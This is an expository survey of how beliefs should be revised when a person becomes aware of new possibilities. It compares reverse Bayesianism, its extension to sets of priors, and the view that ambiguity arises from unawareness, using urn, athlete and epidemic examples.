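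Schipper uses this difference to distinguish the two by their behaviour. An event is null for a person if changing what a bet pays on that event never affects their choices. For the person who is certain there are no green balls, "green" is null and "not green" is not. An unaware person acts as if both were null. Any such test has to be indirect, because mentioning green to someone makes them aware of it. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who has not thought of some of the costs a supplier might face. Asking about such a cost changes the beliefs of a buyer who was unaware of it, but not those of a buyer who had given it probability 0.

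Conditioning also can't raise an event's probability above 0 once it is 0. Conditioning on the event itself would require Bayes' rule to divide 0 by 0, and conditioning on anything else leaves the probability at 0. Unlike a new event, though, an event with probability 0 is already in the state space. Karni and Vierø give examples of both situations. A Newtonian physicist could describe a moving flashlight whose beam travels at the ordinary speed of light, but thought it impossible. Columbus could list drowning, turning back and reaching India as outcomes of his voyage, but not discovering a new continent.

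One common remedy for zero probabilities is to keep a little probability on everything that might be true. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper about people revising their models of cause and effect, notes that this works only if you know which models you are leaving out. A vacuous set of priors doesn't describe unawareness either, because someone who lets the probability of green range from 0 to 1 has already thought of green.

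A person can be unaware of a possibility even when the idea is familiar. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count you as aware of a possibility only if you could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, the Icelanders who built a hydropower plant in 1904 with no thought of how burning coal would affect the climate were unaware of that effect. Somebody who knows what a surprise party is but doesn't think of one at the crucial moment is also unaware of that possibility.

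### Expansion and refinement

An expansion adds new states beside the old ones, while a refinement splits old states into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both with a tenant who is thinking of buying a flat. At first the tenant considers only whether the rent on the present flat will go up or not. Then the tenant realises that the landlord might sell. This is an expansion, because a sale is incompatible with both original possibilities and so adds a third. Next the tenant hears that interest rates may rise. They could rise or not under any of the three possibilities, so each one splits in two, which is a refinement.

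Karni and Vierø draw the same distinction by counting states. They define a state as a full specification of which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If you discover a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, the four old ones and five new ones. If you discover a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two. Syphilis was a new consequence of an old act, and sound recording was a new act.

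Discovering green balls expands the list "red, blue". But if you had written the list as "red, not red", the same discovery would have split the second entry and counted as a refinement.

### What a rule has to settle

To get from the old set of priors to a new one, a rule has to settle four things:

- how the old events translate into the new space;
- whether the ratios between the old probabilities carry over;
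- how much probability the new event gets;
- how that amount is combined with each of the old priors.

The new probabilities depend on how the old prior is translated to the larger set of possibilities. Take the prior that gives red 0.4 and blue 0.6, and suppose green is to get 0.1. Before the discovery, "blue" and "not red" were the same event. If the 0.6 is assigned to "not red", green's 0.1 comes out of it, and the new probabilities are 0.4 for red, 0.5 for blue and 0.1 for green. If only the ratio of red to blue is kept, both of their probabilities fall by 10%, and the result is 0.36, 0.54 and 0.1. The old prior can't determine which translation to use, because it had a single number for "blue" and "not red".

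Sometimes an event has no exact translation. In an example from *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026), one person describes the oil price in steps of $10 and another in steps of 100 yuan, worth $15. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between $75 and $105, which the first person cannot express. The widest dollar range inside it is $80 to $100, and the narrowest one around it is $70 to $110. The probabilities of these two ranges become the lower and upper probability of the yuan statement, so a person with one precise prior can end up with an interval just from translating. The problem is worse if the first person has never considered that the price could be negative, because then nothing they can express is broad enough to contain "below 200 yuan", although the range from $0 to $30 lies inside it.

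### Keeping the ratios is not enough

Suppose we decide that "blue" still means blue and that each prior should keep its old ratio of red to blue, a rule known as reverse Bayesianism. Let ρ be a prior's old probability of red and g the new probability of green. The new prior is then

red = (1 − g)ρ, blue = (1 − g)(1 − ρ), green = g.

Any g below 1 preserves the ratio. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) gives a general version of this formula, in which infinitely many measures on the enlarged space match the old one once you set aside the new states and rescale.

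If nothing restricts g, the probability of green ranges from 0 to 1, and the lower probability of red falls from 0.4 to 0. Its upper probability stays at 0.6, which it reaches when g is 0. The same happens to blue. The line in the catalogue therefore lowers a maxmin chooser's value for a ticket on red from 0.4 to 0. The old beliefs still hold conditional on the ball not being green. The probability of red then still runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so you could pay up to 0.4 for a ticket on red without expecting a loss under any prior, provided the seller refunds you if the ball is green.

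Karni and Vierø accept that their theory does not predict the probability of the new event, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where the prior comes from either. This is a fair answer for someone who can settle on one probability for green, but it is less helpful to someone who holds a set of priors because the evidence doesn't justify a single number. They need a range for g, and almost everything about the new set depends on how wide that range is.

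### Combining the new amount with the old priors

Say the catalogue justifies a range for g from 0.1 to 0.3. We still don't have a new set of priors, because we don't know which values of g go with which values of ρ. A person with one prior and one value of g never has this problem, since there is only one way to put them together. With sets, there are many ways:

| How ρ and g go together | Red | Blue | Green |
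|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.4 with g = 0.1, and ρ = 0.6 with g = 0.3 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| ρ = 0.4 with g = 0.3, and ρ = 0.6 with g = 0.1 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Every ρ from 0.4 to 0.6 with every g from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

All three sets preserve the old ratios and give green the same probabilities, but they lead to different choices. A maxmin chooser is offered either a ticket on red or a certain 0.3. With the first set, the ticket is worth 0.36, so the chooser takes it. With the other two, the ticket is worth 0.28, so the chooser takes the certain 0.3.

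Which set is right depends on what you know about the urn. For example, the maker may have two workshops, one that puts in 10% green balls and divides the rest 40 to 60 between red and blue, and another that puts in 30% green and divides the rest 60 to 40. If you don't know which workshop your urn came from, the first row is correct, and the third row includes urns that neither workshop makes. If you know nothing that connects the amount of green to the mix of red and blue, you have no reason to leave out any of the combinations in the third row. Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity would also require the third row if you were going to learn first whether the ball is green. Using the third row is cautious, but it can discard information, as happened with Ellsberg's urn.

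### A mark on some of the balls

Refinements can be easier to handle. Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a rule for people who become aware of new events and learn something at the same time. They first extend the old prior to the new events in any way that leaves the old probabilities unchanged, then condition as usual. In his example, a patient assigns probability 1/2 to having disease A, 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants and that the tests rule out the second.

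The patient never had a probability for the second variant, but it can't be more than the 1/4 he gave to C. If it was 1/8, the new probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for what remains of C. The probability of A ends up between 1/2 and 2/3 across all permitted extensions, and A stays exactly twice as likely as B. The effect is small because the news, though unforeseen, bears on only one of the old possibilities.

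Now go back to an urn with only red and blue balls, and suppose that red has a probability of exactly 1/2. You discover that some of the balls carry a mark, and you assume nothing about how marks relate to colour. Each colour splits into marked and unmarked. The probability of red is still 1/2 under every extension, so at first nothing seems to have happened. Then someone draws a ball and lets you see that it has a mark. If a share s of the red balls and a share t of the blue balls are marked, the probability of red is now

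(s/2) / (s/2 + t/2) = s / (s + t).

If only red balls carry marks, the probability that a marked ball is red is 1, and if only blue balls do, it is 0. So learning that the ball is marked widens the probability of red from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, and learning that it is unmarked does the same. This is dilation again, here caused by permitting every extension of a single precise prior. Keeping the old ratio doesn't prevent it, because all these extensions gave red and blue equal probability before the draw.

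Piermont proves that whenever the evidence cuts across all the old events in this way, his rule requires only that whatever had probability 0 stays at 0. He accepts this and compares such evidence to a paradigm shift that changes how a person sees everything they had considered before. That comparison seems right for a new physical theory but a little strong for a mark on a ball. Most people would still think red about as likely as blue, and to justify this they need an assumption about marks and colours that their old prior doesn't contain. If the same share of balls is marked in each colour, the probability of red stays at 1/2. If they know only that each share is between 0.2 and 0.4, the probability of red after seeing a mark ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

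## First view: keep the old probability ratios in every prior

The best-known view of how to revise beliefs after a discovery is reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the old probability ratios. Karni and Vierø named the rule and derived it from axioms about choice, for a person with a single prior. Extending it to a set of priors requires further decisions, because two conditions that are equivalent for one prior are no longer equivalent when there are several.

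### States built from acts and consequences

For Karni and Vierø, a state specifies the consequence that each available act would have. In an example from their 2020 paper with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, an injured athlete can take a painkiller or do without it. The athlete thinks of two consequences, being ready to compete next month and being ready only next year, so there are four states. The athlete is sure that competing next month is impossible without the drug and thinks the chances are even with it. So the state "next month with the drug, next year without" has probability 1/2, "next year either way" has probability 1/2, and the other two states have probability 0.

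Then the athlete discovers a third consequence, never competing again. This adds five states, in each of which at least one act ends the athlete's career. The urn is a simpler case of the same scheme. The only act is drawing a ball and the consequences are colours, so the states are the colours, and discovering green increases their number from two to three.

The person must also be able to rank bets on how the acts turn out, such as a bet that pays a prize if the drug gets the athlete ready by next month. Karni and Vierø need these rankings because they infer probabilities from preferences, and they could infer far too little from preferences between two real acts.

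### From preferences to ratios

At each stage the person satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, and so has one prior before the discovery and one after it. Nothing in those axioms connects the two priors. Karni and Vierø add two that do:

- Invariant risk preferences: the person ranks lotteries with known odds over the old consequences the same way before and after the discovery.
- Awareness consistency: if two bets pay the same as each other on every new state, the person ranks them after the discovery as before it.

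Adam Dominiak and Gerelt Tserenjigmid later proved that the first of these follows from the other axioms, so awareness consistency does the real work.

In the urn example, suppose your probabilities are 0.4 for red and 0.6 for blue, and you care only about average winnings. A ticket that pays $60 on red and a ticket that pays $40 on blue are both worth $24, so you are indifferent between them. Now you discover green. Neither ticket pays anything on green, so by awareness consistency you are still indifferent. If your new probabilities of red and blue are r and b, then 60r = 40b, so r/b is 2/3, the old ratio, whatever probability below 1 you give green.

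In general, let S be the set of old states with positive probability, P the old prior and P′ the new one. Karni and Vierø proved that a person satisfies the axioms exactly when the person maximises expected utility at both stages, with the same utilities for the old consequences, and

P(s) / P(t) = P′(s) / P′(t) for all s and t in S.

Equivalently, P(s) = P′(s | S). Conditioning the new prior on the old states gives back the old prior, which explains the name.

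When a person discovers a new act, every old state splits into several finer states and becomes an event. A parallel axiom preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old states. The probabilities of an old state's parts must add up to the probability that state had before the split. Karni and Vierø contrast this with a model by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin in which a person's probabilities depend on how the possibilities are described, so the probabilities of an event's parts can add up to more than the event's probability before the parts were listed.

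Karni and Vierø's third theorem covers states that were already on the list but had probability 0. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease but saw no link between them. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, some probability moves to the newly possible states from the others, again in proportion to the others' old probabilities.

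### The case for it, and some doubts

Karni and Vierø accept that a discovery shows the old model of the world to be wrong. They argue that the person can keep it, because it can still guide choices in the larger world. You had grounds for thinking blue a little more likely than red, and a line in a catalogue about green balls doesn't affect those grounds.

False alarms provide another argument for keeping the old ratios. Suppose you give green a probability of 0.1, and the seller then assures you that this urn has no green balls. If you kept the old ratio, conditioning returns you to exactly 0.4 and 0.6. A rule that altered the ratio could permanently change your beliefs about the other colours because of a possibility that was later ruled out.

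The result does not depend on expected utility. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, showed that it holds for anyone who is probabilistically sophisticated, meaning roughly that a single probability measure can describe the beliefs behind their choices. But this does not extend the result to ambiguity, since no single measure can account for Ellsberg's choices.

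Awareness consistency also looks a lot like the sure-thing principle, since both let you ignore the states on which two acts agree. Anyone who agrees with Ellsberg's subjects already rejects ignoring such states when events are foreseen, and needs a reason to accept it when they are unforeseen.

Another worry is that a discovery can carry evidence about the old events, which the axiom does not allow for. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right answer in every case. Such evidence can come from someone's choice to mention the new possibility. If a supplier tells a buyer about a cost the buyer had never considered, the buyer should ask why. Francetich and Schipper deal with this by applying the ratio rule only to the types of supplier that the buyer still cannot rule out.

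Some economists also doubt that the rule has much content. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, report a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who showed that after a new consequence is discovered, the model makes no definite prediction about choices between the acts a person can actually perform. Suppose the athlete planned to take the drug. Whether he now refuses it or takes it anyway, his choice is consistent with the ratio rule, because he may think the drug might well end his career or think this unlikely. To catch him breaking the rule, we would have to offer him bets on how the treatments would turn out, including the one he didn't choose.

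Schipper replies that the criticism concerns how Karni and Vierø build states, not the ratio rule itself. This seems right, since betting on red in a draw from an urn is an act anyone can perform, and experimenters have begun to test the rule with real choices.

### What act independence adds

The ratio rule does not determine how much probability the new states get. In Karni and Vierø's original model, the person does not expect to discover anything, an assumption they later dropped in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014). Francetich and Schipper require the buyer to give at least some of the new possibilities positive probability, which they call wariness, but this requirement does not determine how much.

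With several acts, the rule also does not determine how to divide the new probability among the new states. To settle the division, Chakravarty and colleagues proposed an assumption called act independence, which requires the outcome of each act to be statistically independent of the outcome of any other. You then need to know only how likely each act is to have the new consequence.

Suppose the athlete learns that the injury could end his career, with a 20% chance if he takes the drug and a 10% chance if he doesn't. Under act independence, the chance that neither act would end it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two old states that had probability 1/2 each keep their ratio, so each gets 0.36. The other 0.28 goes to the new states, as the fourth column of this table shows. The last column covers a different discovery, that the drug is highly addictive.

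| With the drug | Without the drug | Before | After: injury may end career | After: drug is addictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next month | Next month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next month | Next year | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Next year | Next month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next year | Next year | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1 − x |
| Next month | Never | not listed | 0.04 | 0 |
| Next year | Never | not listed | 0.04 | 0 |
| Never | Next month | not listed | 0 | 0 |
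| Never | Next year | not listed | 0.18 | x |
| Never | Never | not listed | 0.02 | 0 |

For example, "never with the drug, next year without" gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, because the athlete was already sure that without the drug he would not be ready next month.

Chakravarty and colleagues say that whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the acts. Whether fracking for gas contaminates groundwater probably has no bearing on whether importing liquefied gas causes a fire. But a person's risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common HIV is in the population.

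The athlete's case looks more like the second example, since the same injury lies behind both outcomes. Suppose that whenever the injury would end his career without the drug, it would also end it with the drug. Then "never, never" has probability 0.10, "never with the drug, next year without" also has 0.10, and the two old states have 0.40 each. The risks are still 20% with the drug and 10% without it, and the ratio between the old states is unchanged, but together those states now have probability 0.80 instead of 0.72.

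Without act independence, you need to know how strongly the outcomes are correlated. For a new act with a chance δ of a given consequence, Chakravarty and colleagues show that the probability of that consequence together with an old state s is

δP(s) + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)P(s)(1 − P(s))),

where ρ is the correlation between the two. The marked balls of the previous section fit this formula if we treat inspecting a ball for a mark as the new act. Let red have a probability of 1/2 and let 30% of the balls carry a mark. With no correlation, the probability that a ball is both red and marked is 0.15, so a marked ball is red with probability 1/2. With a correlation of 0.2 the figure is about 0.196, and a marked ball is red with probability 0.65.

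So the formula shows which assumption is missing, but we still need one. Someone who couldn't justify a single probability for green will rarely be able to justify a correlation involving something they have only just heard of.

### Discoveries that rule something out

Karni and Vierø's original theorem assumes that every old state is still possible after the discovery. The 2020 generalisation drops this assumption, and the addictive drug is its main example. If the athlete takes the drug, he will need rehabilitation, so he won't be ready next month and may never compete again. He therefore lowers his probability for the state "next month with the drug, next year without" from 1/2 to 0.

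To allow for this, Karni and Vierø weaken awareness consistency. The person must keep the old ranking of two bets only if the bets pay the same as each other in every state the discovery removed or added. The theorem then preserves the ratios among the old states that survive. In the athlete's case, only one old state with positive probability survives, "next year either way", so there is no ratio to preserve and x can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. He can still decide, because doing without the drug is now at least as good as taking it in both remaining states.

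Another example, from physics, is the Michelson–Morley experiment, which compared the speed of light in perpendicular directions to look for signs of the aether that physicists thought filled empty space. It found no difference, which ruled out states that the older theory had treated as possible and prompted the work that led to special relativity.

Under this rule, an old state either drops to probability 0 or keeps its probability ratio to the other old states that remain. Karni and Vierø justify this by saying that evidence can support or falsify a hypothesis but never prove it. That explains why some states should drop out, but it is a less convincing reason for keeping all the other ratios fixed, since evidence often makes something less likely without refuting it. For example, the athlete might have learned that rehabilitation usually, but not always, takes more than a month.

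One could handle that case by first adding the new states and then conditioning on the evidence in a state space rich enough to describe it. Karni and Vierø discuss a two-step procedure for their own examples and note that it can produce the same final beliefs as updating all at once. The timing still matters if a decision falls between the steps. An athlete who has realised that the drug could end his career, but not yet that it rules out next month, may still take it.

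They also leave it to the person to judge which states a discovery removes, so two people who follow the rule can respond differently to the same discovery. For example, most biologists took modern genetics to refute Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives, but Trofim Lysenko revived the idea in the Soviet Union. Critics later blamed his influence on farm policy for crop failures.

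### How one prior can become a set

In the models so far, the person has a single prior both before and after the discovery. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, allow the discovery to create ambiguity. The person starts with one prior and maximises expected utility, but after the discovery may hold a set of priors and choose by maxmin. Unambiguity Consistency requires that the original states remain unambiguous, though the new ones may be ambiguous. Likelihood Consistency requires that the original states keep their relative likelihoods. They give axioms that characterise the maxmin preferences meeting both conditions.

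If "unambiguous" means that every prior in the set gives a state the same probability, the two conditions fix the form of the set after an expansion. (The formula and the urn below illustrate the conditions and do not come from the article.) Let p be the old prior, δ the total probability of the new states, and Q a set of probability measures over the new states alone. Each prior in the new set gives an old state s the probability (1 − δ)p(s) and a new state t the probability δq(t), where δ is fixed and q can be any member of Q. The maxmin value of an act f is then

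V(f) = (1 − δ) Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) + δ · min over q in Q of Σ q(t) · u(f(t)),

where the first sum runs over the old states and the second over the new ones. The person is an ordinary expected utility maximiser about the old states and cautious about the new ones.

Suppose again that you give red 0.4 and blue 0.6. The catalogue now tells you that a fifth of the balls are green or yellow, and that each of these colours makes up at least a twentieth of the urn. So red falls to 0.32 and blue to 0.48. Green can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, and yellow makes up the rest of the 0.2. Tickets that pay 1 unit of utility have these values:

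| Ticket pays on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Blue | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Red or blue | 1 | 0.80 |
| Green | not listed | 0.05 |
| Yellow | not listed | 0.05 |
| Green or yellow | not listed | 0.20 |

The tickets on red and blue are together worth as much as the ticket on "red or blue", but the tickets on green and yellow are together worth only half as much as the ticket on "green or yellow". This is the pattern from Ellsberg's urn, confined to the new colours. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid conclude more generally from their model that we can understand ambiguity aversion as a systematic preference for betting on old states over newly discovered ones.

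The example needs two new colours to produce ambiguity. If green were the only new colour, fixing red at 0.32 and blue at 0.48 would fix green at 0.20 in every prior. A refinement can produce ambiguity by splitting just one old state, because the split creates two new states. For example, red could stay at exactly 0.4 while the probability of "red and marked" ranged from 0.1 to 0.3.

This makes Unambiguity Consistency a demanding condition. You must have an exact probability for "one of the new colours", even if you have none for either colour separately. A catalogue that states the total would give you one, as in Ellsberg's urn, but more often you learn that green balls exist and have only a rough idea how many there are. If the probability of green could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of red runs from 0.28 to 0.36. Every prior still makes red two-thirds as likely as blue,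 so Likelihood Consistency holds, but neither red nor blue is unambiguous any more.

Other models also introduce ambiguity along with the new states. In a model by Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper, as Karni and Vierø describe it, a person learns to draw finer distinctions and then has Bewley-style Knightian preferences, so they cannot compare some bets on the finer events. In *Learning under unawareness* (2022), newly learned states start out ambiguous and become less so as evidence accumulates.

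### Starting with a set

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid also extend their model to a person who already chooses by maxmin before the discovery, and they call the resulting rule reverse full-Bayesianism. Full Bayesian updating is the generalised Bayes rule, and running it backward, as the name suggests, gives this condition on the new set C′ and the old set C:

{ P′(· | S) : P′ in C′ } = C.

In words, if you condition every new prior on the old states, you recover the old set.

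For each old prior, the equation requires at least one new prior with the same probability ratios between the old colours, so you can't use the discovery to drop the prior that gave red 0.6. Every new prior must also keep the ratios of some old prior, so you can't add one that gives red 0.7 given that the ball is one of the old colours. Your ambiguity about red and blue, given that the ball is one of the two, therefore stays the same.

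For instance, suppose the old probability of red ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and we add the same green and yellow balls as before. If we combine every old prior with every admissible split of the new 0.2, the probability of red ranges from 0.32 to 0.48, as does that of blue, and the probability of each new colour ranges from 0.05 to 0.15. The ratio of red to blue still ranges from 2/3 to 3/2.

The condition allows more than one new set, since all three of the previous section's ways of combining the old priors with a range for green satisfy it. Awareness consistency was equivalent to keeping the ratios for a single prior, but it is not for a maxmin chooser with a set of priors, so we can't rely on that equivalence to choose among the three.

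In the earlier example, the urn comes from one of two workshops. The prior that gave red 0.4 goes with 10% green balls, and the prior that gave red 0.6 goes with 30%. Before you hear of green, a ticket that pays 1 on red is worth 0.40 and a ticket that pays 0.41 on either red or blue is worth 0.41, so you prefer the second. After the discovery, the ticket on red is worth 0.36, its value under the first workshop, and the other ticket is worth 0.41 × 0.7 = 0.287, its value under the second. You now prefer the ticket on red, even though each prior has kept its ratio of red to blue and neither ticket pays on green.

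The reversal happens because the two tickets have their worst cases in different workshops. It cannot happen if the set contains every combination of an old prior with an admissible probability of green. The worst old prior for a bet is then the same whatever the probability of green, so the common payoff on green does not affect the comparison. In this example the tickets are then worth 0.28 and 0.287, and you keep your preference.

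A maxmin chooser who wants to satisfy awareness consistency therefore has a reason to use the full set of combinations, but that set includes urns that neither workshop makes. If the set is meant to record what the evidence allows, it seems better to include only the two workshops' urns and give up the axiom. Nothing about the workshops casts doubt on the old ratios of red to blue, and an axiom about bets is no reason to believe in an urn that nobody produces.

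### Doubts about the prior itself

Schipper questions why anyone should keep the old ratios when the list of events behind them has turned out to be incomplete. He thinks the rule is more plausible for ordinary discoveries than for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which can change a person's whole outlook. His 2025 note models someone who is not fully confident in their prior and shows that even a tiny doubt can make them appear to break the rule.

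The person has a second-order belief, which is a probability distribution over priors, and acts on whichever prior has the highest second-order probability. Schipper takes this idea from Pietro Ortoleva, whose model has people abandon their favoured prior when something happens that it made very improbable. In Schipper's version nothing has to happen, since becoming aware of a possibility is enough. The whole set of priors also changes, because each prior has to give way to measures on the larger state space. The procedure has three steps:

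1. Replace each old prior with one or more updates that keep its ratios.
2. Divide the old prior's second-order probability among its updates.
3. Act on the update that now has the highest second-order probability.

Schipper's example uses two abstract propositions, but it works just as well with red and blue balls, some of which turn out to carry a mark. The favoured prior gives red 1/2 and has a second-order probability of 0.9. Its rival gives red 2/3 and has 0.1. After the discovery there are four states, which we can list in the order red marked, red unmarked, blue marked, blue unmarked. The favoured prior has ten updates, one for each whole number k from 1 to 10:

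(1/2 − 1/(2k), 1/(2k), 1/2 − 1/(2k), 1/(2k)).

When k is 1, no balls are marked, and when k is 10, nine in ten of them are. Red has a probability of 1/2 in all ten, as the rule requires. The rival has just one update, (3/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which keeps red at 2/3. (The note prints other figures for this update, but they add up to 3/4 for red and so do not fit the rival prior.)

The favoured prior's 0.9 is now split evenly among ten updates, so each gets 0.09, while the rival's single update gets 0.10. The person therefore switches to the rival, and the probability of red jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. An observer would think the person had broken the ratio rule, even though every prior kept its ratios and the second-order belief kept its totals. Greater initial confidence in the favoured prior doesn't prevent this. If that prior starts with 0.99 and has a hundred updates, each gets 0.0099, which is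 still less than the rival's 0.01.

Schipper presents this both as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism and as a generalisation of it. The criticism is not very strong, because the switch depends on how many pieces we cut the favoured prior into. With eight updates instead of ten, each would get 0.1125 and the person would not switch. The number of ways marks might be distributed has no bearing on whether red is more likely than blue. The person also has to act on one best guess to switch. A person who averaged over the priors would give red a probability of about 0.517 both before and after the discovery. A maxmin chooser who kept all the priors as a set would value a ticket on red at 1/2 both times.

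The generalisation also seems too rigid for transformative discoveries, which one would expect to shake a person's confidence in the favoured prior and so lower its share of the second-order probability. Schipper applies reverse Bayesianism to the second-order belief as well, so the second-order probabilities of the favoured prior's updates must still add up to 0.9.

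## Second view: ambiguity comes from unawareness, so discovery shrinks the set

Under reverse full-Bayesianism, a discovery leaves a person exactly as unsure about red and blue as before. In *Ambiguity and Awareness*, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020) expect a discovery to make the person less unsure. On their view, people hold several priors because the right probability depends on something they haven't thought of. Once they discover it, they can assign probabilities to the ways it could turn out and use these to average the priors. Someone who had thought of everything would have a single prior and maximise expected utility.

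### An epidemic and two responses

In the paper's example, a policy-maker faces a new disease. She can run a cheap hygiene campaign or quarantine the whole population. Quarantine works if she acts before cases reach a critical level, and she knows the chance of acting in time is 4/5. Containing the disease through the campaign has a utility of 1, containing it by quarantine 1/2, and failing to contain it 0. So quarantine has an expected utility of 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5, and the campaign's expected utility equals its probability of success.

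She knows that the campaign's success depends on whether people comply. But trials in other countries with similar compliance have found success rates that differ by more than chance can explain, so something else must matter, and she doesn't know what. She could average the trials, but her country belongs to one particular group of countries, and the average is wrong for every group. She could weight each trial by how closely its country seems to resemble hers, but the weights would be guesses that she couldn't defend to the public or to a colleague who guessed differently. Or she could keep the whole range of success rates.

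The missing factor turns out to be household size. The first two columns of figures give the correct prior for each size, and the last gives her prior after the discovery.

| | Small households | Large households | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High compliance, campaign works | 3/11 | 9/26 | 5/16 |
| High compliance, campaign fails | 0 | 9/26 | 3/16 |
| Low compliance, campaign works | 4/11 | 0 | 1/6 |
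| Low compliance, campaign fails | 4/11 | 4/13 | 1/3 |
| Campaign works (total) | 7/11 | 9/26 | 23/48 |

Before the discovery, her set contains the first two priors and every average of them, so the campaign's probability of success runs from 9/26, about 0.35, to 7/11, about 0.64. If she follows maxmin, the campaign is worth 9/26, which is less than 2/5, and she chooses quarantine. Then she becomes aware of household size and gives small households a probability of 11/24. The campaign now succeeds with probability

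11/24 × 7/11 + 13/24 × 9/26 = 23/48,

or about 0.48, and she prefers it to quarantine. Nobody has told her that households in her country are small. She has only realised that their size matters.

Grant and colleagues describe her original choice as an instance of the precautionary principle. But the switch depends on her using maxmin, and their model doesn't specify how a person should deal with ambiguity. If she instead valued each option at a weighted average of its worst and best cases, with a weight above about 0.19 on the best case, she would choose the campaign even before the discovery.

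After the discovery, she also knows what to find out next. If she can look up household size before acting, she can run the campaign where households are small and impose quarantine where they are large. That plan is worth 11/24 × 7/11 + 13/24 × 2/5, or about 0.51, which is better than either response alone.

### How the priors merge

The general model describes the world with a list of statements, each true or false. The person is aware of some of them. Let π be the prior she would have if she were aware of them all, and let u assign true or false to each statement she is unaware of. Her set of priors is the convex hull of the measures π(· | u), meaning those measures and all their weighted averages. Grant and colleagues call such priors coherent. If she is unaware of n statements, there are 2ⁿ possible values of u, so the set has up to 2ⁿ different priors at its corners.

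Suppose she becomes aware of one missing statement, p. Each of her old states splits in two, according to whether p is true. Any two corner priors that differed only over p merge into one:

π(· | v) = π(p | v) π(· | v, p) + π(not p | v) π(· | v, not p),

where v is one way the statements that are still missing could turn out. So the number of states doubles and the number of corner priors halves.

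Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls, and you have not thought of two facts that affect the mix: which of two workshops filled the urn, and whether it is an old or a new model. The probability of red is 0.8 for an old urn from the first workshop and 0.6 for an old one from the second. For new urns the figures are 0.4 and 0.2. All four combinations are equally likely. At first your probability of red ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. When you discover that there are two workshops, the priors for old urns merge into their average, 0.7, and those for new urns into 0.3, so the range shrinks to 0.3 to 0.7. When you discover that there are two models, only 0.5 is left, and you would reach the same result if you made the discoveries in the other order. The range for an event you could already describe can never widen, because an average can't lie outside the numbers it averages.

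When ordinary news arrives, the person applies the generalised Bayes rule, and the news also affects the weights in later mergers. Suppose the policy-maker first learns that compliance will be high. The campaign then succeeds for certain if households are small and with probability 1/2 if they are large. When she later discovers that household size matters, she should give small households a weight of only 1/4, because people in large traditional families are more inclined to follow instructions, so high compliance makes large households more likely. The campaign's chance of success becomes 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. She would get the same figure if she discovered the role of household size first and then conditioned on high compliance.

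An axiom that Grant and colleagues call unanimity ties the smaller state spaces to the largest one. A person unambiguously prefers one act to another if she still prefers it however both are mixed with a third act. This amounts to preferring it under every prior in her set, as in Bewley's rule. Under the axiom, she has such a preference exactly when she would have it if fully aware, however the missing facts turned out. A fully aware policy-maker would prefer the campaign if households were small and quarantine if they were large, so an unaware one cannot have an unambiguous preference between them. If quarantine were worth only 0.3, the campaign would be better in both cases and the unaware policy-maker would have to prefer it unambiguously.

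Half of this axiom is close to the sure-thing principle. If the missing facts would not change the ranking, being unaware of them shouldn't change it either. The other, more demanding half requires her to hesitate already if some fact she has never thought of would reverse the ranking. Grant and colleagues justify this by arguing that representative evidence would reveal the reversal even if nobody knew its cause, as the conflicting trials did.

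### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists had connected ambiguity with unforeseen possibilities well before this model. Mukerji (1996), in *Understanding the nonadditive probability decision model*, showed that people who know their picture of the future is incomplete will have non-additive beliefs. Under such beliefs, the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events need not add up to the probability that one or the other happens. Ghirardato (1995), in *Coping With Ignorance*, derived a similar result from axioms about choice.

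Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, explain Ghirardato's approach with a person who can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti. The investment gains 10, or loses 100 if there is a revolution. The person has thought only about whether it will rain, but sees that the investment could gain or lose in either weather. Ghirardato uses a belief function, a non-additive measure that gives a result the total probability of the states the person has considered that guarantee it. Neither rain nor dry weather guarantees the gain or the loss, so each has probability 0, but both guarantee "gain 10 or lose 100", which has probability 1. These are also the lower probabilities of a set of priors that lets each result have any probability from 0 to 1.

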